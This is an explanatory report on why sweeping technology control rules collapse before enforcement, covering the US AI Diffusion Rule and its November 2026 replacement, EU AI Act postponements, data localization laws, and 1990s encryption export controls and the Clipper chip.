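# Why ambitious technology control rules collapse between publication and enforcement

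## How a published rule becomes an enforced one, and how it can fail on the way

A technology control rule is a binding legal measure that limits who may make, sell, export or use a technology, or where firms may keep the data it handles. Governments have written such rules for encryption software, chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, AI systems, and personal data on foreign servers. Some sweeping rules collapse after publication, meaning that the government withdraws, suspends, heavily dilutes or long delays them before enforcing their main duties, or never enforces those duties.

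In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced AI models. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and companies had to comply from 15 May. On 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was therefore law for four months before anyone was due to comply, and it remained law after officials declined to apply it.

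### From draft to first enforcement

An American agency drafts a rule under a power that Congress has granted by statute. If the draft is significant, because of its economic effects or the policy questions it raises, the agency sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA examines the cost-benefit analysis, checks the draft against the President's policy preferences and gathers the views of other departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) says this review usually takes 90 days or less.

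The agency then publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. It revises the text, sends it through OIRA again and publishes the final version. An agency generally cannot enforce a rule it has not published.

Every final rule has an effective date, the day it becomes part of the law. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) puts the usual minimum at 30 days after publication, or 60 days for major rules to give Congress time to review them. A rule may also have a compliance date, the day from which people must obey it, which can be months or years later. Even specialists can confuse the two. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "had been set to take effect on May 15, 2025", but that was its compliance date.

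The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duties to propose a rule first, invite comments on the proposal and wait before the rule takes effect. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which has legal force immediately, and collect comments afterwards, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Critics then dispute a rule that is already law, rather than a proposal that BIS could still easily change.

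The exemption also makes a rule easy to suspend. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions from blacklisted organisations to their affiliates, and suspended it within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension under the same exemption, and in it BIS said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule.

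The European Union has similar stages under different names. An EU regulation, a law that binds directly in every member state, enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. Its duties may start later, from a date of application. EUR-Lex's *Joint Practical Guide*, the manual for people who draft EU law, distinguishes these dates, which correspond roughly to the American effective and compliance dates. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its bans on certain practices applied only from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose AI models from August 2025. Most of the rest followed on 2 August 2026.

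The first enforcement action, such as an inspection, a refused licence or a fine, is a further stage and can come after the compliance date. For example, in the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, when the article on fining them did not yet apply.

The two systems also differ in who can postpone or halt a rule. Changing a date in an EU regulation normally requires the Commission to propose an amendment and the Parliament and the member states' governments to agree to it. A US agency can amend its own rule, and in May 2025 Commerce achieved most of the practical effect of a repeal by issuing a press release.

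Some statutes cannot operate until the government writes further rules. India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government did not issue the necessary rules until November 2025, and it gave firms another eighteen months before most duties would apply. A law like this can fail without being repealed if the ministry never finishes the rules. American courts can partly remedy this by ordering an agency to take an action it has unreasonably delayed, but only if somebody sues.

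### Why there is a gap, and what opponents can do with it

Although things often go wrong between publication and compliance, governments leave a gap because firms and the state need time to prepare. Firms have to learn what the rule demands and change their contracts and systems. The state may also need to set up new bodies and adopt implementing measures before the duties start, which EUR-Lex gives as one purpose of deferred application.

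The AI Diffusion Rule had an ordinary gap of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sets a general compliance period of 120 days from publication, and one year for three technical paragraphs. The licence exceptions, which remove the need for a licence when a transaction meets set conditions, took effect immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them before they had to comply with the new requirements.

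But the gap between publication and enforcement also gives opponents time to act, while the rule has few supporters. Companies can lobby against it, and foreign governments can complain. A court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. Congress can void it by passing a resolution under the fast-track procedure in the 1996 Congressional Review Act, or forbid the agency to spend money on it.

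A new president may also take office before a rule is enforced. New presidents commonly send agencies what TRG's *Responding To Freeze Memos* (2017) calls a freeze memo. The January 2017 memo told agencies to postpone for 60 days any rule they had published that had not yet taken effect. It did not cover rules that had taken effect but had not reached their compliance date. The AI Diffusion Rule was still waiting for its compliance date when the presidency changed hands on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect.

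A rule is probably easiest to reverse before its compliance date, when no official has a case open and few firms have finished paying for compliance. Afterwards, the firms that paid have some reason to want their competitors held to the same standard. The date also forces a decision, since a government that does nothing will have to enforce the rule. Commerce made its announcement two days before compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule was due. The EU acted nearly as late in postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or built into regulated products). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the regulation postponing them was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have applied.

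A government might avoid this trouble by tying a rule's start to readiness instead of a calendar date. The Commission proposed something like this for the high-risk duties, but the final text has fixed dates. That fits the EU's drafting manual, which warns against wording that leaves people unable to work out when a provision applies. Fixed dates make planning easier for firms, but they also let opponents of the rule know exactly how long they have to fight it.

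### Six ways for a rule to end early

The endings differ in what remains on the books.

- Withdrawal removes the duty from the law. In December 1998 the US dropped a condition that tied certain encryption exports to key recovery, a way for the state to obtain or rebuild a decryption key by legal order.
- Announced non-enforcement leaves the text alone, but officials declare that they will not apply it, as with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 2025.
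- Suspension switches a rule off for a stated time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) did this to the Affiliates Rule for one year.
- Postponement moves the compliance date, as the EU did for high-risk AI.
- Dilution keeps the rule and shrinks the duty. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law had a broad requirement to store data in the country, and a 2022 decree narrowed it for foreign firms.
- Replacement puts a new rule in the old one's place. Indonesia did this in 2019, when a new regulation let most private firms keep data abroad.

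A rule can fail in stages. After May 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, kept a few pieces and introduced different controls on chips.

A company that relies on an announcement of non-enforcement is depending on officials' restraint, because the rule has not been repealed and still applies to it. GAO concluded that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, because it altered the rights and obligations of the companies concerned. GAO did not yet count the planned repeal as a rule, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out.

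### What does not count, or counts only in part

A bill counts as a published rule only if it passes. India's government withdrew its Personal Data Protection Bill in 2022, and Brazilian lawmakers cut a local-storage clause from an internet bill before passing the rest in 2014. Both episodes are evidence of resistance to data localization (a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country), but neither ended a duty that was already in force.

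The same goes for drafts, including leaked ones. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Governments often drop drafts, and review exists partly to let them do so. Publication is different because the government has then publicly committed itself.

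A rule that officials enforced for years and then repealed is different from one that collapsed before enforcement. People obeyed the repealed rule, and its end may only mean that it had achieved its purpose or that the technology had changed.

American encryption policy only partly fits the pattern of rules that collapse before enforcement. The US government already controlled encryption exports in the 1990s and enforced those controls. But it failed in its attempt to use them to press for key escrow, an arrangement that keeps a copy of a decryption key where the state can get it by legal order, and for its successor, key recovery.

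Two of the newer cases are also partial failures. The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before it was suspended. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but much of the rest of the Act went ahead on schedule.

| Measure | Published | Due to bind | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US key-recovery condition on mid-strength encryption exports | December 1996 | January 1999 for products without key recovery | Commerce dropped the condition in December 1998 |
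| Indonesia: duty to keep data centres in the country | October 2012 | October 2017 | A 2019 regulation replaced it and freed most private firms |
| Brazil: local-storage clause | Never (part of a bill) | None | Lawmakers cut it before passing the bill in 2014 |
| Vietnam: local-storage duty | June 2018 | January 2019, though it needed a decree | The decree of August 2022 narrowed it for foreign firms |
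| India: Personal Data Protection Bill | Never (bill of December 2019) | None | The government withdrew it in August 2022 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | July 2024 | August 2026 and August 2027 | The EU moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025, parts in January 2026 | Commerce announced non-enforcement in May 2025 and repealed most of it in November 2026 |
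| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | At once | BIS suspended it in November 2025, and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 |

### Why a list of failures cannot explain failure

Every case in this table was picked because it went wrong, so a feature they all share is not necessarily the cause.

Suppose that six rules collapsed and that companies had fought five of them. That looks like strong evidence against the companies. Now suppose that thirty comparable rules survived, and that companies had fought twenty-five of those. Of the thirty contested rules, five fell, or one in six. Of the six uncontested rules, one fell, which is also one in six. Industry opposition would then predict nothing, and nobody could have found that out from the failures alone. (The numbers are invented. The real count of surviving rules is much harder to come by, partly because a rule that works quietly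 makes no news.)

Failed rules alone can show that a condition isn't necessary for collapse. For example, the Affiliates Rule collapsed without a long gap before compliance, so rules don't collapse only when governments leave such a gap. But showing that a condition makes collapse more likely also requires rules that faced the same condition and survived.

The suspected causes also tend to occur together. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and a new administration had also taken office. This one case therefore fits at least three explanations of why the rule collapsed.

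There are five competing explanations for why these rules collapse. The first is ally friction, where friendly governments resist a rule that needs their cooperation or lowers their standing, and the government behind it gives way. The second is industry burden, where firms facing compliance costs and lost sales press for relief until they get it. The third is a lack of implementation capacity, because governments publish duties before they have the staff, technical standards and systems to apply them. The fourth is weak political and legal foundations, which leave a rule exposed as soon as power changes hands or somebody challenges it. The fifth is that the rules were badly conceived, and their collapse corrected a mistake.

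## The AI Diffusion Rule, from publication in January 2025 to repeal in November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule grew out of controls aimed at China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. A year later its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those controls, and BIS extended them to other countries that it considered risky. These earlier rules restricted even small shipments, but only to certain destinations, while the Diffusion Rule applied to large shipments anywhere in the world.

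According to the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), training the most advanced AI models requires large clusters of chips, and Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. Model weights are even harder to protect than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS wanted developers to build the largest clusters where the risk of theft or diversion was low, and to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security. The rule did not restrict people from using the models over the internet.

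### How BIS measures computing power

BIS expressed the rule's limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of combined multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step is two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length puts different kinds of calculation on a common scale. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

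Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The Diffusion Rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which the H100 far exceeds. The rule also covered some less powerful chips with high performance relative to their chip area.

A shipment's TPP is the sum of the TPP of its chips. Dividing any limit in the rule by 15,800 gives the number of H100s it allowed. A newer chip with twice the TPP would count twice as much toward the same limit.

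### Who could buy chips, and how many

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. BIS eased that requirement depending on where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

Buyers in eighteen allied or partner countries faced the fewest restrictions. Ten were members of the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company based in one of these countries, with no parent elsewhere, could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying once that it would not pass them to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

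BIS kept its existing strict controls on China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. By default, it would refuse licences for those countries and for their companies, wherever the companies operated.

Every other country received a cap, including Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, and EU members such as Poland and Portugal. BIS would presume approval of licences for each country until they totalled 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further ones. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is 50,000 H100s. If a country's government gave Washington satisfactory security assurances, BIS could raise the cap to as many as 100,000 H100s.

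Small orders did not need a licence. Each buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and send BIS a certificate that the buyer was within its limit. These orders did not count towards the country caps, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

BIS also created a manufacturing exception, which let private companies receive chips without a licence in order to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models. It widened an older exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

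### Larger allowances for trusted data centre operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator that BIS had vetted and that had agreed to security conditions. The rule offered this status in two forms.

Companies from the United States and the eighteen allied countries could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries but limited how they spread their computing power. An American company had to keep at least 50% of its computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

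A national authorisation was open to companies from almost anywhere except the embargoed countries, and it gave each company a separate allowance for each country where it operated. The allowance grew every quarter until 2027. BIS set it to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
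|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances, at most | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, per company per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Chips under a national authorisation did not count towards the country cap, and several companies could hold one in the same country. A capped country could therefore have obtained more than 50,000 chips. With two approved companies, it could have had about 640,000 more by 2027. BIS wanted the caps to push companies into seeking approval and accepting its security conditions. How tight the caps were in practice would have depended on how readily BIS granted these authorisations, but the rule ended before that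 became clear.

### The first export control on model weights

BIS also added entry 4E091 to its control list to cover the weights of advanced AI models, those trained with at least 10^26 computational operations.

If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed during training, a cluster of 50,000, a country's entire cap, would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations. The 1,700 chips of a small-order buyer would need nearly five years. A capped country that put all its chips in one cluster could thus have trained a model above the threshold, although BIS expected the largest models to far exceed that threshold by the end of the decade.

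BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It chose a threshold of 10^26 operations because developers had already stored models below that level in many countries, and foreign companies offered similar ones. A lower threshold would therefore have achieved little. Its experts also expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten national security much easier.

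BIS would presume refusal of licence applications for these weights outside the allied countries, on the grounds that one leak could put a model permanently in the wrong hands. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allied countries could still store weights without a licence in any country that was not under embargo, provided that the facility met certain security standards. Those standards were due to take effect in January 2026.

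The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. BIS judged that the benefits of these models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them. The control would therefore have narrowed automatically as open models improved.

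The rule reached beyond American companies through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS applied it to model weights that foreign developers had trained on controlled chips. It also extended the existing version for advanced chips from certain destinations to the whole world. BIS now claimed authority, for example, over a chip made in Taiwan with American tools and sold in Portugal.

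### From publication to non-enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 and took comments until the compliance date of 15 May. The docket contains 67 public comments (BIS, 2025).

Commerce announced on 13 May, before the comment period ended, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

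Commerce said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon (2025), a company that sells information on trade risks. Both are objections to controlling sales to the whole world. Neither contradicts BIS's finding in January that large clusters abroad could be a security risk, which the controls were meant to address.

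BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the announcement. Companies were to check for hidden Chinese ownership and verify customers' statements about who would use the chips and for what purpose. Kharon interpreted this as a narrower focus on China's access, and the rule BIS eventually issued supports that interpretation.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS published no repeal in 2025, although that year's regulatory agenda, the government's list of planned rules, had an entry called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), in a review of developments up to June 2026, still described what had happened as an "informal rescission".

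Companies could not ignore the text in the meantime, because parts of it restated or reinforced guidance that BIS had given before 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those parts were still valid. A company deciding whether it could lawfully ship a chip therefore had to work out which parts of the abandoned rule repeated policies that BIS still held.

BIS kept changing related rules while the Diffusion Rule went unenforced. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. BIS would now review applications for these chips case by case if they met set conditions, instead of presuming refusal. An exporter could therefore request an individual decision on H200s for China, even though the unenforced Diffusion Rule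 still required officials to refuse chips for Portugal once the country had reached its cap.

A replacement seemed close in February 2026, when BIS sent the White House a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", named after the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it, so the official record does not show whether it would have repealed the Diffusion Rule or what would have replaced that rule. BIS issued the rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule eight months later.

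### What the November 2026 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new interim final rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. According to the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, had written the rule and directed its release. The announcement said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and did not mention the Diffusion Rule.

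The new rule nevertheless removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That reach brings foreign-made chips under BIS's authority wherever they go, so that other controls can apply to them, but it does not by itself require a licence for every sale.

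The main addition concerns remote access. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, traces the problem to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the agency's export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent access to them in a third country.

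Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Computing power is significant above a combined 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

Several features make this control hard to avoid:

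- Operators cannot get under the threshold by dividing the work among data centres that share resources as a single system, because BIS adds them together.
- The control applies if a data centre begins serving these customers after the chips have arrived, even if its operator had no part in the original sale.
- Building the American chips into a foreign-made machine does not exempt them, however small their share of its value.

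Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

BIS also restored the pre-Diffusion Rule licence requirements for physical exports to countries it considered risky, including the Gulf states. It then extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. Exporters do not need a licence to supply American-owned companies in these five countries, but they must report the exports.

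BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted data centre chips if they came from a designer it had not approved. The new rule also gives the factories that make and package chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### How much of the original aim came back

| Subject | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where advanced chips need a licence | All, with exceptions | The earlier list of risky countries, plus five more |
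| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s for most countries | None |
| Remote use by Chinese-owned companies | Some buyers had to promise not to rent out chips for training the most advanced models | Licence needed for data centres providing more than about 760 H100s |
| American companies' data centres abroad | Limits on the share in each country for those with universal authorisation | No such limits, and no licence for chips going to the five added countries |
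| Model weights | Licence needed from 10^26 training operations | Control repealed |
| US authority over foreign-made advanced chips | Worldwide | Worldwide |

The effort to keep advanced computing away from China has resumed, with stricter controls on remote access than before. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS dealt with rented computing mainly through those buyers' promises and by warning American cloud companies to ask where a customer would take the finished weights. Both measures applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to train one, so the new threshold covers customers far too small to train such a model, including some who only want to run or adapt an existing one.

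The effect on ordinary buyers varies by country. A Polish company no longer faces a national cap or needs a licence. A Malaysian-owned company has lost the exception that would have let it buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It may find very large purchases easier, since BIS no longer has to refuse applications once Malaysia reaches a fixed number of chips, but that depends on how officials use their discretion.

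BIS did not revive its attempt to control how AI computing power is distributed around the world. In January 2025 it had wanted American companies with universal authorisation to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and the largest clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries. An American cloud company can now build in Malaysia without any such limit, as long as it complies with the rule on remote access. BIS has also dropped its attempt to use export licences to keep advanced model weights in secure facilities.

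Morrison Foerster places both rules in a longer trend in which BIS has expanded its controls on China's access to computing since October 2022, with some setbacks. This description fits the controls aimed at China, but it fits the Diffusion Rule's caps on friendly countries less well, because BIS had not tried such caps before and has not returned to them.

The November rule could still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster has suggested that companies comment on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres.

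## Encryption export controls and key escrow in the United States, 1993 to 2000

The AI Diffusion Rule used export licences to push data centre operators into accepting security conditions. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration had similarly used them to press technology companies to give the state a way to read encrypted messages.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Governments had long been its main users, but by the early 1990s companies were building it into phones and office software, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would become useless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the United States had no limits on using or importing encryption, and officials doubted that they could introduce any, but they did control exports. Most companies did not want to make a separate,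 weaker version of a product for foreign customers, so export limits also affected what Americans could buy.

In April 1993 the administration announced its first proposal, the Clipper chip, which would offer phone users strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every chip's key.

### How the Clipper chip worked

The chip used a cipher (a method of encryption) called Skipjack, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, had designed. The NSA kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build a device that used the cipher but left out the government's access. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), describe the system from the inside, since Miles Smid managed the programme and Dorothy Denning reviewed it. It worked as follows:

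1. Officials programmed each chip with a serial number and its own 80-bit key, the unit key. They split the unit key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury.
2. When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for that call, the session key.
3. Each chip sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its unit key, along with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all the chips shared.
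4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and would not decrypt the call if the test failed.
5. Investigators with legal authority to tap the call opened the block with the family key and read the serial number. They sent it to both agencies, obtained the two parts of the unit key, and used the rebuilt key to unlock the session key and then the call.

The split relied on an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ:

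unit key = part A ⊕ part B

Either part alone was a random string that revealed nothing about the unit key, so a corrupt official at one agency could not have listened to anybody. But the complete unit key could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt. Investigators were supposed to erase it when their authority to listen ran out.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the checksum, a discovery he recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 made-up blocks will pass. A user could feed invented blocks to a chip until it accepted one, then send that block in place of the real one. The recipient's chip would work normally, but investigators who opened the block would find nothing they could use.

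Blaze had tested a card for computers, not a phone. Denning and Smid replied that the search would take about 42 minutes, far too long for a live call, and that AT&T's phone device gave users no way to test blocks. They also said that later cards would lock up after too many bad attempts. The flaw was therefore a problem for encrypted email but not for the phone calls that Clipper was meant to cover. It let users escape wiretapping, which was the government's whole reason for building the chip, but it did not expose anyone's messages.

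### Public comments and sales

NIST proposed the design as a federal standard in July 1993 and approved it the following February. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) lists 320 comments, from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the think tank New America, counts only two of the comments as favourable.

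The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the total partly reflects its organising. But opposition extended beyond activists. Kehl and colleagues also cite a March 1994 poll in which 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

Fifteen of the industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the cipher being secret. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. Eight industry organisations and 28 individuals said the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. Lost sales later became the main argument against the government's policy, but at this stage even companies raised them less often than secrecy.

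NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose limits on encryption. But documents summarized in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* show that the FBI thought Clipper-style encryption had to be mandatory inside the United States. FBI director Louis Freeh said publicly in 1997 that American manufacturers should have to build in access.

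Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, so it depended on finding buyers. AT&T had planned to sell a phone encryption device with an ordinary cipher, but officials persuaded it to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a large number of the devices. A government briefing from February 1993, published by EPIC, describes a plan for 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each. The $9 million would probably have come from a Justice Department fund of confiscated assets.

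It is unclear how many of the devices AT&T sold. Blaze writes that no other company made a full product with the escrow system. In his caption to a Flickr photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, he adds that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

### Export permission as leverage

In July 1994 the administration agreed to work with companies on a voluntary system in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys. By 1996 officials were calling this "key recovery" instead of "key escrow" and presenting it as a service for people who had lost their keys.

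The administration also offered companies looser export limits in return for developing key recovery. The State Department had generally refused to let companies export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, except to banks and American-owned subsidiaries. On 30 December 1996 the administration issued an interim final rule that moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with key recovery at any key length. Companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years, after a one-time review, if they committed to developing key recovery during that time. Licences for these 56-bit products lasted six months, and a company that fell behind on its plans could lose its licence.

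At first companies seemed willing. Eleven of them, including Apple and IBM, formed a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members. But in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy ended, Jarvis and Martin doubt that all of them meant to deliver key recovery. Jim Bidzos, chief executive of RSA Data Security, a cryptography company and founding member, wrote in September 1997 that key recovery resembled handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

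### How much stronger is a 56-bit key?

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker with no better method has to try them one at a time, so each extra bit doubles the search. The difference between the two export limits was therefore

2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

Researchers had publicly broken a 40-bit key by 1995, and in January 1997 breaking another took three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so trying them all at that speed would have taken about 26 years.

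But attackers could simply use more computers. The Congressional Research Service notes that somebody broke the standard 56-bit cipher in 1997, within a year of the government's offer. In July 1998 the EFF did it for less than $250,000. (The Congressional Research Service says this took nearly 100,000 networked PCs 22 hours and 15 minutes, but those figures appear to come from a later attempt, in January 1999.)

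By then many companies wanted 128-bit keys. An attacker able to break one 56-bit key a day would need 2^72 days, or more than ten billion billion years, to break a 128-bit key. The 56-bit limit allowed much stronger keys than the 40-bit limit had, but they were already too weak for customers who expected a well-funded attacker.

### The evidence at the time

In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study ordered by Congress. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government gradually relax export controls but not abolish them. The council considered key escrow unproven, and advised the government to experiment with it but not promote it aggressively. Kehl and colleagues regard the study as strongly in favour of encryption. Vice President Al Gore nevertheless described his October 1996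 plan, which tied exports to key recovery, as broadly consistent with the study.

Opponents of the controls also counted foreign encryption products, to show that customers abroad could buy from non-American suppliers. In 1993 an association of software publishers found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones in 1997. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries.

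A count of products doesn't show how many people used them or how well they worked. The 1999 researchers found strong encryption in at least 167 of the products, or about a fifth. Officials conceded that strong foreign products existed but said few people used them and some were weaker than their makers claimed.

Still, a foreign substitute could appear quickly. The American company Network Associates owned PGP, a 128-bit encryption program that it could not export. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had written its own version from a printed book of specifications, which anyone could legally export. A Dutch firm then sold that version under the PGP name.

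The best-known estimate came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, which forecast in 1998 that the policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. The total included lost sales of encryption, slower growth in industries that relied on it, savings that companies would miss by using the internet less, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy. Nobody could check the forecast against events, because the government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

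A subcommittee of the President's Export Council, an advisory body, provided more direct evidence in a September 1998 report. It found that business customers required encryption and would drop a product without it. American software companies were responding by pairing their programs with foreign encryption, which the subcommittee said was building up competitors in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

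In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, considered what any system would need to give police quick access to keys on a large scale. They concluded that such a system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than one without key recovery. A store of keys gives thieves and dishonest insiders another way in, however good the cipher is. They also thought that building such a system securely was far beyond what anyone knew how to do.

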